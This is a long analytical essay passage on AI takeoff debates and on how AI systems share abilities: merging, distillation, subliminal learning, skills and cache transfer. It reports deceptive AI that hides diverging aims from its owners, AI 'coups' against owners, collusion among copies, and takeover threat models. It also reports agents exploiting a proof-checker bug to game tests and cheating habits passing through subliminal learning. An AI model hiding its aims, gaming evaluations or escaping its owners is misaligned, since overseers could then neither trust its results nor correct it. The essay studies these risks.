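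Caplan's figure assumes about a hundred generations a year, each with the same risk, but a legal order that survived the first few generations might become safer. Hanson did not rely on that defense. He said that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he could, and that even if people survived the era of ems, he could say little about what would follow.

Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 discussion, had raised a harder problem. People keep their wealth only if somebody can make the ems obedient, but an owner with that much control could also use the ems to take over the world, and would then have no need to honor anyone else's shares. Hanson replied that people can see any new technology as a total war, and that a total war exists once enough of them believe in it. This is a good reason not to encourage a race, but it doesn't show that the owner with the most ems would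 hold back.

### Why he still doubts a foom

Hanson has since kept arguing that a local takeoff is far less likely than a fast one. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software may help people write still better software, but this gives the project no lead if everyone else benefits in the same way. He imagined that somebody in the year 1000, told that industry was coming and involved iron and coal, might picture a blacksmith forging an industry alone and threatening the town with it. Hanson thought that expecting one project to invent superintelligence was a similar mistake, because a system that is good at many mental tasks needs thousands of good parts.

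In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compared his view with Drexler's proposal that powerful AI should come as many narrow services, often from separate firms. Hanson had argued that few innovations are "lumpy", or very large, and Drexler made a similar claim about tasks. The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would probably come first but expected a single unified agent to outperform them eventually, as systems trained in one piece had already done in vision and language. Hanson answered with the economics of firms. A company tends to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination or is hard to cover in a contract. Otherwise it usually does better to buy, which keeps most firms from growing huge. But the same reasoning would favor one big system if the parts of a mind need tight coordination, and Hanson gave little evidence that they don't.

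In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that AI was at least a century away and that most work on its risks could wait until people knew more. Progress since then is strong evidence against that forecast, but his argument about sharing does not depend on it.

After the release of ChatGPT, Hanson set out in 2023 what a foom would require:

- One small venture finds a single, extremely powerful innovation.
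- It keeps other ventures from using the innovation while its AI grows.
- The AI becomes far better than its rivals at almost everything important, and can also coordinate its own enormous operations.
- It is an agent with its own plans and goals rather than a tool.
- It behaved as its owners wanted in testing, but after its growth its aims have almost nothing to do with theirs.
- The owners fail to notice in time, because the change is too fast or because the AI hides its intentions.

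He again put the probability well below 1 percent. But the conditions are not independent. An innovation powerful enough to satisfy the first condition would also make the AI more likely to outgrow both its rivals and its owners' tests, so multiplying six separate small chances gives too low a number. Critics attacked the last condition in particular. Developers often don't know what a new model can do until well after they have trained it, so owners could miss something even in an AI that is not superintelligent. Hanson thought that a transition of about ten years would give ordinary testing enough time to find such problems.

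Several of these conditions also apply only to a local takeoff. A collective takeoff needs no secret or decisive innovation, and Hanson himself predicts something like it. To reassure readers about that case, he compares AI ventures with today's organizations, whose leaders already divert some of the gains to themselves and occasionally seize power. He thought people could tolerate AI ventures that were two or even four times as costly to control. In his view, some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but people as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was a small part of the economy.

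### Many copies of one design

That comparison assumes that ventures fail separately, but Hanson's own argument about standards is a reason to doubt this. If AIs converge on a common design, an improvement that one venture finds can spread quickly to the rest, and so can a fault. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson went further and expected companies to train a few machine minds intensely and then copy the best of them, which would produce "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects". The economy might then consist mainly of a few docile people, each copied trillions of times. Millions of firms could depend on the same handful of minds, and a mind that turned on its owner in one firm might do the same in all the other firms using it. Even without a shared fault, the AIs could bargain at people's expense, like the paperclip and staple AIs, and Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that they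 might then "do a synchronized takeoff".

Convergence could also help a single company. If a company runs a million copies of its best model, the copies can share everything they find without the company selling any of it. The copies would then work as a group, so Hanson's rule that groups beat loners would favor whichever company had the most copies. At Jane Street, Hanson accepted a version of this danger involving emulations. An emulation that is almost right does not work at all, but a working one has everything the scanned person knows. If computing were already cheap when the first team succeeded, that team could quickly make a great many copies. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

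## The case that groups of AIs will be the first superintelligence

Hanson expected improvements to spread through an economy of many AIs. A third group of writers goes further and argues that a network of AIs may itself become superintelligent. The network might do nearly everything a person can, and later far more, while each AI in it remained limited.

### Services that build services

The idea goes back to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler noted that developers build AI by carrying out research tasks, such as comparing network designs, and that the resulting products provide services, such as translation. He expected AI to automate human tasks step by step, including those in AI research, where each advance would help with the next. The whole collection of research tools would then improve without any single tool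 having to rewrite itself.

Drexler separated developing an AI from using it. A translation service needs extensive knowledge of the world, but it doesn't need the system that trained it. Developers can keep that system elsewhere, feed it data from every copy of the translator in use, and release improved versions. If one of the available services develops new services, the collection can acquire any ability it lacks. Drexler's workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) summarize this as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

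The success of general models is evidence against Drexler's expectation that AI services would be narrow. But it doesn't undermine his account of improvement, because a general model that writes training code for its successor is also providing a research service. The account doesn't require trade, since one company could own all the services and use them without selling any.

### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the first such system may be a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. They point out that AI abilities are uneven, so a model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem but make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If agents have different gaps, one can do what another cannot.

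Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyze the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary. Together the agents produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

However, the agents in this example differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all the tools to one agent. The case for a patchwork is stronger when the differences are harder to remove. Developers often surround a model with software that guides it through a particular job, which can make it better at that job and worse at others.

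Prices would also encourage a division of labor. The most advanced models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support many specialized agents, which could hand tasks to one another or buy the skills they lack. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents. But hiring a cheap agent for work that an expensive one could also do doesn't give the group a new ability unless it spends the savings on something it could not otherwise afford.

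Better models may also leave fewer gaps to fill. When the patchwork paper appeared, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

A patchwork AGI might go unrecognized at first, because tests of individual models would not detect it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

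- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general.
- New combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into a stable, heavily connected cluster, which the paper calls an "intelligence core".

Only the first of these is direct evidence. A dense cluster could be a busy payment service, and agents are hard to follow on a map of the network because they can delete, copy and restart themselves. The network may also include people, and the paper still counts it as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the AIs set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs.

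### From human-level AIs to a superhuman group

*From AGI to ASI*, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, asks what could happen after AI reaches human level. It defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. A single ASI may consist of millions of running copies.

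Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all operate at once: larger models, new methods, groups of agents, and recursive self-improvement. The group route could work even if individual models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient software (3 times). At that rate, a developer that could run a thousand human-level AIs could run a million of them three years later.

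The million AIs would still have to work together. Human organizations need layers of management because one person can talk to only so many others. An AI chief executive could, in principle, communicate directly with every worker. Alternatively, auctions and prices could guide the agents without any of them understanding the whole system. A company might design such a group, or one might grow out of a market for AI services. The paper leaves open which kinds of task suit central direction and which suit markets.

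They say digital minds have several advantages that increase with compute. AIs can read several books in seconds, think faster on better hardware, hold more in memory and move to a different computer. Two other advantages matter more for exchange. A developer can train one specialist and start ten thousand copies when demand rises. Copies of the same model can also pool what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights. Agents can share recordings of their experience too, though watching another agent's decisions is not always enough to learn to make good ones.

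#### Three ways for a group to improve itself

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three kinds, by analogy with human history. In the "genetic" kind, AIs produce better code and designs for their successors. In the "memetic" kind, they produce things that save later AIs effort, such as tools, proofs, notes and training data. In the "cooperative" kind, they divide up the work and specialize. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand.

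A group of AIs can improve through specialization as well as by adding agents. Suppose specialization saves the group a fifth of its compute. The group can use that compute to run more agents, which take up narrower specialties and save a little more. The process continues only while further specialization keeps saving compute.

The authors are unsure how much specialization will matter for AI. Developers usually create today's "specialists" by giving different instructions to the same general model, so the groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from having different skills. People specialize partly because learning an occupation takes years. An AI that can copy any skill it needs avoids most of that time, so it has less reason to depend on a partner. Specialists could still be worthwhile if they were much cheaper to run, or if each had built up a long history with a particular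 project.

#### What could hold a group back

Larger groups need more compute and energy, and therefore more money. They also need more coordination, and the effort this takes could grow until it cancels the benefit of adding agents. How quickly that happens is a matter for controlled tests of groups. Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles to AI progress in general, with something that might offset each:

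| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models need more good data than people produce | AIs generate data through simulation and practice |
| Money and resources | Spending, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | AI earns more and becomes more efficient |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods may never reach AGI | Researchers find new methods, perhaps with AI help |
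| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI researchers become better and more numerous |
| Abstraction barrier | Models that learn from human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Groups grow larger, or AIs learn directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to measure general ability above human level | AIs help create and run the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or a public backlash lead to limits on AI | Economic and military rivalry overrides the limits |

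Adding more AIs to a group looks like a weak way to overcome the abstraction barrier. According to the paper, a model with only pre-Newtonian science to learn from probably could not reason its way to general relativity. A million copies of that model would also lack calculus. Human groups did get past Newton, but some of their members could form new concepts. More copies would help if each had even a small chance of finding a new concept, but not if that chance were zero.

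Groups of AIs could be especially hard to evaluate, because agents that share discoveries also share ways to cheat on tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. A group whose members copy whatever scores well may therefore get better at fooling its tests without becoming more capable.

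### Intelligence as something social

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the picture of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primates grew more intelligent as their groups became larger. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and bureaucracy created systems that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to know what the accounts did for the economy. The paper expects the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine their results.

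This history may be a poor guide to AI because developers can enlarge or copy a model, so they may have less need for a society.

The paper also cites its authors' own experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer. The models' reasoning resembled a debate among several points of view, and the researchers traced part of the models' advantage on hard problems to this pattern. Training that rewarded only correct answers made base models' reasoning more conversational. These results support the view that disagreement helps reasoning. But each debate took place inside one model, which also suggests that a single system can produce its own disagreement and may not need partners.

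All three recent papers have mostly Google authors, and Franklin co-wrote two of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

### Would the AIs trade or merge?

Yudkowsky had already suggested that AIs able to exchange everything might stop being a group. The essay *AGIs as collectives* suggests that it may be useful to think of a group of cooperating agents as one AGI. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* adds that the AIs would not need to merge their goals. Copies of one AGI, all loyal to the same person, could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. It would be odd to call it "trade" when one copy gave another a piece of code, since nobody would be buying or selling.

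Hanson's point about when firms make things and when they buy them goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because markets are costly to use. Buyers have to find a supplier, agree on terms and enforce the contract. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) presents Coase's argument alongside Friedrich Hayek's 1945 point that markets coordinate knowledge scattered among many people.

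The same reasoning applies inside a single AI. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) considers a system whose parts compete for computing resources. If every artificial neuron had to compete with every other, the competition would use more computing than the useful work. With too few competing parts, competition would reveal little about how much computing each function needs. A single AI might therefore contain a small market, so prices alone do not prove that the traders are independent.

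Economists disagree about whether AI will make firms larger. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that it may, because the usual limits on a firm's size seem to come from human traits. People communicate slowly, know things they cannot put into words, and often dislike work. AIs may have none of these problems, and a firm can pass an improvement in one agent to all the others. In one model they cite, AI makes it cheap for a firm to maintain many different abilities, and the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few enormous ones.

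*The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts smaller firms, because agents can also find suppliers, negotiate and enforce agreements more cheaply. It adds that knowledge now goes out of date faster, which makes a wide range of in-house skills expensive to maintain. Firms would still keep some work inside, especially work that depends on records and systems that are hard to replace. AI lowers the cost of both buying and managing. Whether firms shrink or grow depends on which cost falls further, and Coase's theory alone cannot settle that.

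#### What markets add

Markets reduce the need for communication. Suppose a manager has to divide chips among a million agents. If each agent explains its needs in 500 words, the manager has 500 million words to read. If an hour of chip time has a price, each agent can compare that price with what the hour is worth to its own work, and the manager doesn't have to read anything. AIs read quickly, which makes this advantage smaller, but they also write quickly, so the manager could have more to read.

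Markets also let firms try different approaches at the same time, so one planner's mistake does not affect everyone. This matters more if the planner's workers are all copies of one model and share its faults.

A single owner could reproduce much of this by charging its departments for chips and paying rival teams to pursue different ideas. A market between owners who want different things is harder to replace. Two companies need only agree on terms to trade, but to merge they must settle who controls the combined company. As long as owners control their AIs, we should expect companies mostly to direct their own AIs and trade with each other. AIs that had escaped their owners' control might be able to merge.

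Central direction probably suits work like training one large model, where the parts must fit together closely and the agents share weights and goals. Markets do better when useful knowledge is spread among different owners and buyers can easily check what they are getting.

Prices can also mislead. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply too fast, and buyers cannot reliably tell which ones. Those machines take over, until AI produces only more AI and human consumption falls to zero. An economy of AIs could therefore grow without getting better at providing what people want.

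The third position is strongest as a claim that superhuman ability may first appear in many AIs running together, and much weaker as a claim about trade. If the AIs are all copies run by one company and they pull ahead of everyone else's, the result is a local takeoff, as Yudkowsky expected, even though no single copy is superintelligent.

### Which of them expect speed

Drexler made no assumption about pace. He thought automated research on basic AI methods could be fast and still safe, because people could guide and test the finished services without slowing the research. But he expected the research to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

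Tomašev and colleagues allow for either a slow or a sudden start. Skills might accumulate gradually in the network, or someone might introduce a much better program for dividing tasks among agents. Such a program would produce a jump, but perhaps only once, because it would make better use of abilities the agents already had. Further acceleration would require the group to use its new ability to improve itself. They propose safeguards against this runaway process but don't predict that it will occur. They also compare AI with electricity and information technology, where businesses had to reorganize before they saw much benefit. They think the network could grow faster than the safeguards if connecting agents becomes almost free.

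Genewein and colleagues say, with low confidence, that AI would probably progress fairly smoothly from human level to a weak form of superintelligence. They think it could get there within a decade or two. They don't rule out recursive self-improvement making the change much quicker, but even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish. Evans and colleagues give no timetable, but they expect intelligence to grow "like a city" and say that the intelligence explosion has in a sense already begun.

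The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* makes the plainest prediction of speed, claiming that companies staffed and managed entirely by AIs will grow and improve at "unprecedented speed" because they can copy, distill and merge their workers. This argument is mainly about what one company can do with its own AIs, and it would hold even if the company never traded with another.

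## Can one AI system pass its abilities to another?

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AIs could not easily trade what they had learned. As a test, he asked whether there was any standard database of learned content that a programmer could "buy off the shelf and plug into your amazing new system," and he knew of none. In 2026 a developer can download learned content in several forms, many of them free. These forms differ in how much ability they transfer and in how closely related the source and receiving systems must be.

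### Copying and merging weights

Copying a model's weights preserves all its abilities, whatever the design of the recipient's own model. The recipient needs only suitable hardware and the software that runs the copied model. But the recipient then has two separate models, and its own has not improved. A company with a good legal model can download a chemistry model and send chemistry questions to it, but the legal model will still lack the chemistry knowledge needed for a patent case.

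Combining two models into one is harder. The simplest method is to average their weights, which can work if both models are versions of the same base model trained further on different material. Developers can also subtract the base model's weights from a trained model's weights to isolate what the training changed, then add that difference to another copy of the base.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer resources. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If one layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W plus a multiple of the product BA. The adapter has only about 65,000 numbers, so it takes few resources to train, store and send.

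An adapter comes close to passing Yudkowsky's test, but it fits only the base model it was trained for. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Models from different families differ in the number and size of their layers, so the weight that an adapter is meant to change may not exist in the other model. Even layers that do the same job may use different coordinates, just as square C7 can be a different place on two maps of the same city.

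Sharing a design is not enough to let two language models combine their abilities by averaging their weights. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong essay that scores the two men's forecasts, one reader pointed out that averaging works only if the models began from the same random starting weights and went through the same early training. Another replied that this rules out the vast majority of pairs.

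### Merging across families

Researchers are trying to translate between the coordinates of different models. Chen and colleagues trained a network to convert adapters made for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, into changes to an adapter for Meta's Llama. They tested the result on six sets of tasks in which a model extracts information, such as names and relationships, from text. With these changes, the Llama model averaged 71.4 points out of 100, compared with 78.4 when the researchers trained it directly on the tasks and 84.4 for the specialized Qwen models.

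The converted adapter did better than direct training on one set of tasks, involving descriptions of vehicles. Llama scored 86.7 with the adapter and 79.5 with direct training, while Qwen scored 98.9. This suggests that some useful ability passed from Qwen to Llama. But the converting network also learned from a small amount of task data, so the gains did not come only from the adapters.

Dou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SuperAI*, combined fifteen specialist models, in fields from law to physics, into a single host model. They gave a specialist and the host the same prompts and recorded each model's internal state at the end of each prompt. They compressed each state to 128 numbers and found the rotation that best lined up the specialist's states with the host's. They then trained a small network inside the host to push its states toward the specialists' translated states and its answers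 toward the correct ones. The method is much like Yudkowsky's suggestion that two AIs could start a common language by looking at the same apple together.

The new method raised a Llama host's average score from 46.7 to 54.2 and a Qwen host's from 56.2 to 61.3. Two earlier methods had lowered both hosts' averages, in one case by 12.9 points. The new method raised the Llama host's mathematics score from 16.7 to 40.7 but lowered its coding score from 39.7 to 28.3. Dou and colleagues report that lining up the states helped, though some of the improvement must come from ordinary learning from the correct answers.

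These hosts had only about 3 billion weights each. Methods that need no extra training are even more limited. According to *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026), most assume a single architecture, and researchers have shown them working mainly on models with under a billion weights. A March survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), still treats merging across architectures as future work. So developers can't yet count on buying a skill for one model family and installing it in another.

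### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation avoids the problem of matching weights, because the student model changes its own weights in whatever way reproduces the teacher's outputs. In its simplest form, the student trains on text that the teacher writes, so the two models can have different designs.

In a richer form of training, the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60 percent and "nurse" 30 percent, the text would contain only one of those words, but the student learns the probabilities of both. The student's developer needs access to these probabilities, and the two models should divide text into tokens in the same way. For pairs that don't, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained the student only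 on the tokens that both models number identically.

The developer has to pay for the training, and the student model may still fall well short. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a distillation method called FuseLLM brought the Llama model to an average of 63.2, about 15 points below direct training on the tasks. This result covers one method and one type of task, so it doesn't show how much distillation loses in general. Distillation is popular. A commenter on the forecasting essay said hobbyists were already moving abilities from GPT-4 into versions of Llama by training them on text that GPT-4 had written.

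### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output can learn more than the examples show, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. The preference did not pass between models with different bases, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

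A model can pass an ability to another copy of the same model through text unrelated to that ability. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, which it then did correctly 95.2 percent of the time. They had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting letters or spelling, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Training Nemotron, an Nvidia model, on text from a Qwen teacher had little or no effect. It scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 for a control model. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training brought it to 80.9 percent.

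One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), is that giving a model a new trait also slightly shifts its other outputs, in a pattern that depends on the model's internal structure. A student model with the same structure can recover the trait from that pattern, while one built differently can imitate the same outputs without acquiring the trait.

Later experiments suggest that models can be related to different degrees. Tang and colleagues used number sequences to pass a preference for an animal from a teacher model to a student model, and varied what the two had in common. They used small research models, mostly from the Pythia family. For each pairing, they counted the students that came to favor the animal more than any control student did.

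| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but most of the effect disappears without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

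Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is, even between closely related models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, and mostly vanished when the test instructions differed from the training instructions. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but only in a very small model.

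Subliminal learning is too unreliable to be a good way to sell a skill. It matters more as a risk of distillation, because a buyer could acquire habits that nobody meant to sell. Dubiński and colleagues altered a model so that it cheated at a computer chess game, then trained copies of the original model on number sequences that the altered model had generated. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original.

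### Written skills

The closest thing to Yudkowsky's database is a collection of what agent developers now call skills. A skill is a folder with written instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. An agent reads the instructions while it works, and its weights stay the same. The giver and receiver need only a common language and software that can find and open the files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2 million skills in public collections.

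Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate of AI agents from 33.9 to 50.5 percent in a test of 87 tasks. The test covered 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Success rates rose by 28.8 points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering tasks, probably because models already learn a lot about software in training.

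Models did worse with skills they had written for themselves. In this part of the study, a model first wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session of the same model was then given them. In all three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, the success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. They examined a few of the runs to find out why. Often the second session never opened the skill files, and in other runs it relied on a mistake in them. One skill listed a scanned object's measurements as millimeters, and agents that followed it got the object's mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

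In the investment tasks of *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents loaded the skills they had written in nearly every run, but their accuracy rarely improved. Unopened skill files therefore cannot fully explain the lack of improvement.

Models do much better if they can test and revise what they write. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), models refined their skills using a verifier that checked the results. This raised the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the *SkillsBench* tasks by about 40 points each. Claude's skills also raised the scores of six other models by 35 to 44 points. GPT-5.2 scored 69.8 percent with its own skills and 65.0 percent with those written by Claude, another company's model.

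The size of these gains calls for some caution. Li and colleagues found that the self-written skill behind their clearest success amounted to an answer key. The model had written it inside the test environment, and it named the exact faults the agent had to fix. A skill's value depends on how well it works on new tasks.

Other experiments show that written skills can transfer between model families. *SkillFM* (2026) describes a system that learned to write skills from the experience of a Qwen model. On simulated household tasks, its skills raised the success rates of GPT, Llama and Mistral models by 21.5 to 43.4 points. Developers can't move skills stored in adapters between such different models. In *SkillAdam* (2026), researchers gave skills written for GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which reached 76 to 81 percent of the larger model's performance, depending on the method used to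 produce the skills. Some of the gap must be due to the smaller model being weaker.

A group of models may even write better skills than any of its members. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on several models' experience led to 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 percent for skills based on a single model's experience. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI systems can gain from one another's work, although the combined skills may also have been based on more experience in total.

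Written skills seem to transfer more easily between models than between jobs. The same study found that a PDF-reading skill tuned to one profession lowered scores in another by 4.8 to 7.5 points. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compared skills across eleven models and found that skills for a small step could help with a new task, while skills for a whole task made performance worse. Skills written as text also transferred better than skills written as code.

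The main limitation of a skill file is that it can hold only what its author can put into words. Someone who can recognize a friend's walk from across a street could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. An agent must also reread the file for each new job, whereas a model trained on the skill can use it without looking anything up.

### Passing internal states

Models can also exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to each other. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token at every layer in a KV cache, which it uses to produce later text. The cache holds much more information than the model's written summary of a document would.

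If two models' caches have the same shape, a program can put one model's cache directly into the other. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) does this with pairs of Qwen models. The versions with 4 billion and 8 billion weights both have 36 layers and store the same amount in each, so the transfer needs no training. But most models from different families don't match.

*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) gets around this by training a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that another can use. The receiving model's average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 percent higher than that of the individual models. Compared with exchanging text, the method was about 3 to 5 percent more accurate on average and 2.5 times as fast. Models therefore do lose some accuracy by exchanging text, but the loss in these tests was fairly small.

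If every pair of models needs its own converter in each direction, the number of converters grows quickly as models are added. Ten models would need 90 to exchange states, but they can all read the same English text. A cache also records only one model's work on one document, so the receiver retains nothing from it after the job unless someone trains the receiver on the results.

### Kinship and architecture

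The faster and more direct ways of sharing mostly work only between closely related models. Models built from the same base can average their weights, use each other's adapters and pick up traits from each other through unrelated text, which is called subliminal learning. To share between model families, developers have to train a translator, and the results are weaker and less predictable. Written language works between almost any models, but it carries less at a time. Even in subliminal learning, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, earlier studies found that hidden influence reaches a different model more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

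Yudkowsky made an exception for agents in one "code-clade", meaning agents built on the same code. Today the relevant clade is a group of models that share a trained base. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model can use every channel between them, but may be able to exchange only text with its rivals' models.

The Pythia models in the third row of the table have identical architectures but still pass on very little, although the debaters expected two AIs with the same architecture to have much less trouble sharing. The models' starting weights and the order of their training data matter more than their architecture.

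What people in 2008 called an AI's architecture is now divided among the network's design, its weights and the software around the model. The design is fairly simple, and many companies use nearly the same one. Most of the ability is in the weights, which differ from model to model. The surrounding software finds files, runs programs and decides what the model sees. It also affects how well shared skills work. Li and colleagues found that the same Gemini model, given the same skills, succeeded on 60.8 percent of tasks in Google's own agent software and 52.8 percent in another company's.

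### Who was right about sharing?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores each forecast by whether later events would have surprised someone who believed Yudkowsky more than someone who believed Hanson. It finds that Hanson did better on both forecasts about sharing. AI designs did converge, mostly on a type of neural network called the transformer. Developers also routinely reuse parts of trained models, for example by connecting a language model to one that processes images. The essay acknowledges that people, not the AIs themselves, did the sharing.

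Several commenters disagreed. One thought two language models would find it nearly impossible to exchange what they had learned, except by training on each other's outputs. Another pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw away what the old ones had learned, as one would expect if Yudkowsky were right.

Later experiments support part of each side's argument. Yudkowsky was largely right about the obstacle. Models that learn separately represent things differently, even if their designs are identical, and training on examples is often easier than translating between their representations. But he was wrong to infer that an AI's learned content would have to come from its own work. Distillation and written skills let a model gain from another's learning without reading its internal representations. AIs have also begun to do some of the exchanging themselves,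 using skill files.

Hanson was right that designs would converge and that useful content would spread. But convergence mainly made it easier to share software and research ideas. It helped much less with sharing the contents of separately trained models. Hanson also expected serious AI projects to import the facts in Lenat's database Cyc and translate them into their own formats, but developers trained their models on ordinary text instead.

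The essay also favors Hanson's way of making forecasts. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), he advised trusting a concept about the distant future only after it had proved useful on familiar cases. He based his forecasts about sharing on ordinary economics, and they were fairly accurate.

Whether one project's improvements help another depends on what counts as an AI's "source code". In the essay, it means the design, and a better transformer design does help everyone who builds transformers, once they train new models with it. A commenter argued that the modern equivalent is the weights, because training is in effect a search for a program and the weights are the program it finds. If an AI discovers a better training method, it can describe the method in a few pages for any developer to use. But if it improves by adjusting its own weights, other developers need a copy of those weights or enough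 of its outputs to train on.

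## Would AI systems and their owners trade improvements or keep them?

A training method that fits in a few pages is easy to pass on, which makes it hard to sell. This problem predates language models. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that programs inside large computer systems should trade with one another. Machine owners would charge programs for memory and processor time, and the programs would pass these costs on to their users, adding a royalty for their authors. Prices would direct resources to the programs that could make the best use of them, without a central planner.

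Miller and Drexler wanted each program to keep its knowledge hidden and sell "knowledge-based services", charging for each use. If programs sold the knowledge itself, buyers' copies would tend to lead to more copies that earned the creator nothing, so people would have less reason to produce knowledge. Charging per use would also make it cheaper to build on other people's work. If someone combines five sophisticated programs into a simple new one and sells copies, the price has to cover all five, because a customer might buy it just to get one of them. With a charge per use, occasional users would pay little.

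AI companies now mostly sell access to models that they run on their own computers. This arrangement protects the seller best, but it also improves the buyer least, unless the service is AI research.

### What a market in improvements needs

Traders need common formats, or the buyer cannot use what it buys. Written skills work with almost any model, while adapters and internal states mostly do not. Agents also need a common way to make offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists several recent standards for this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol let agents message each other.

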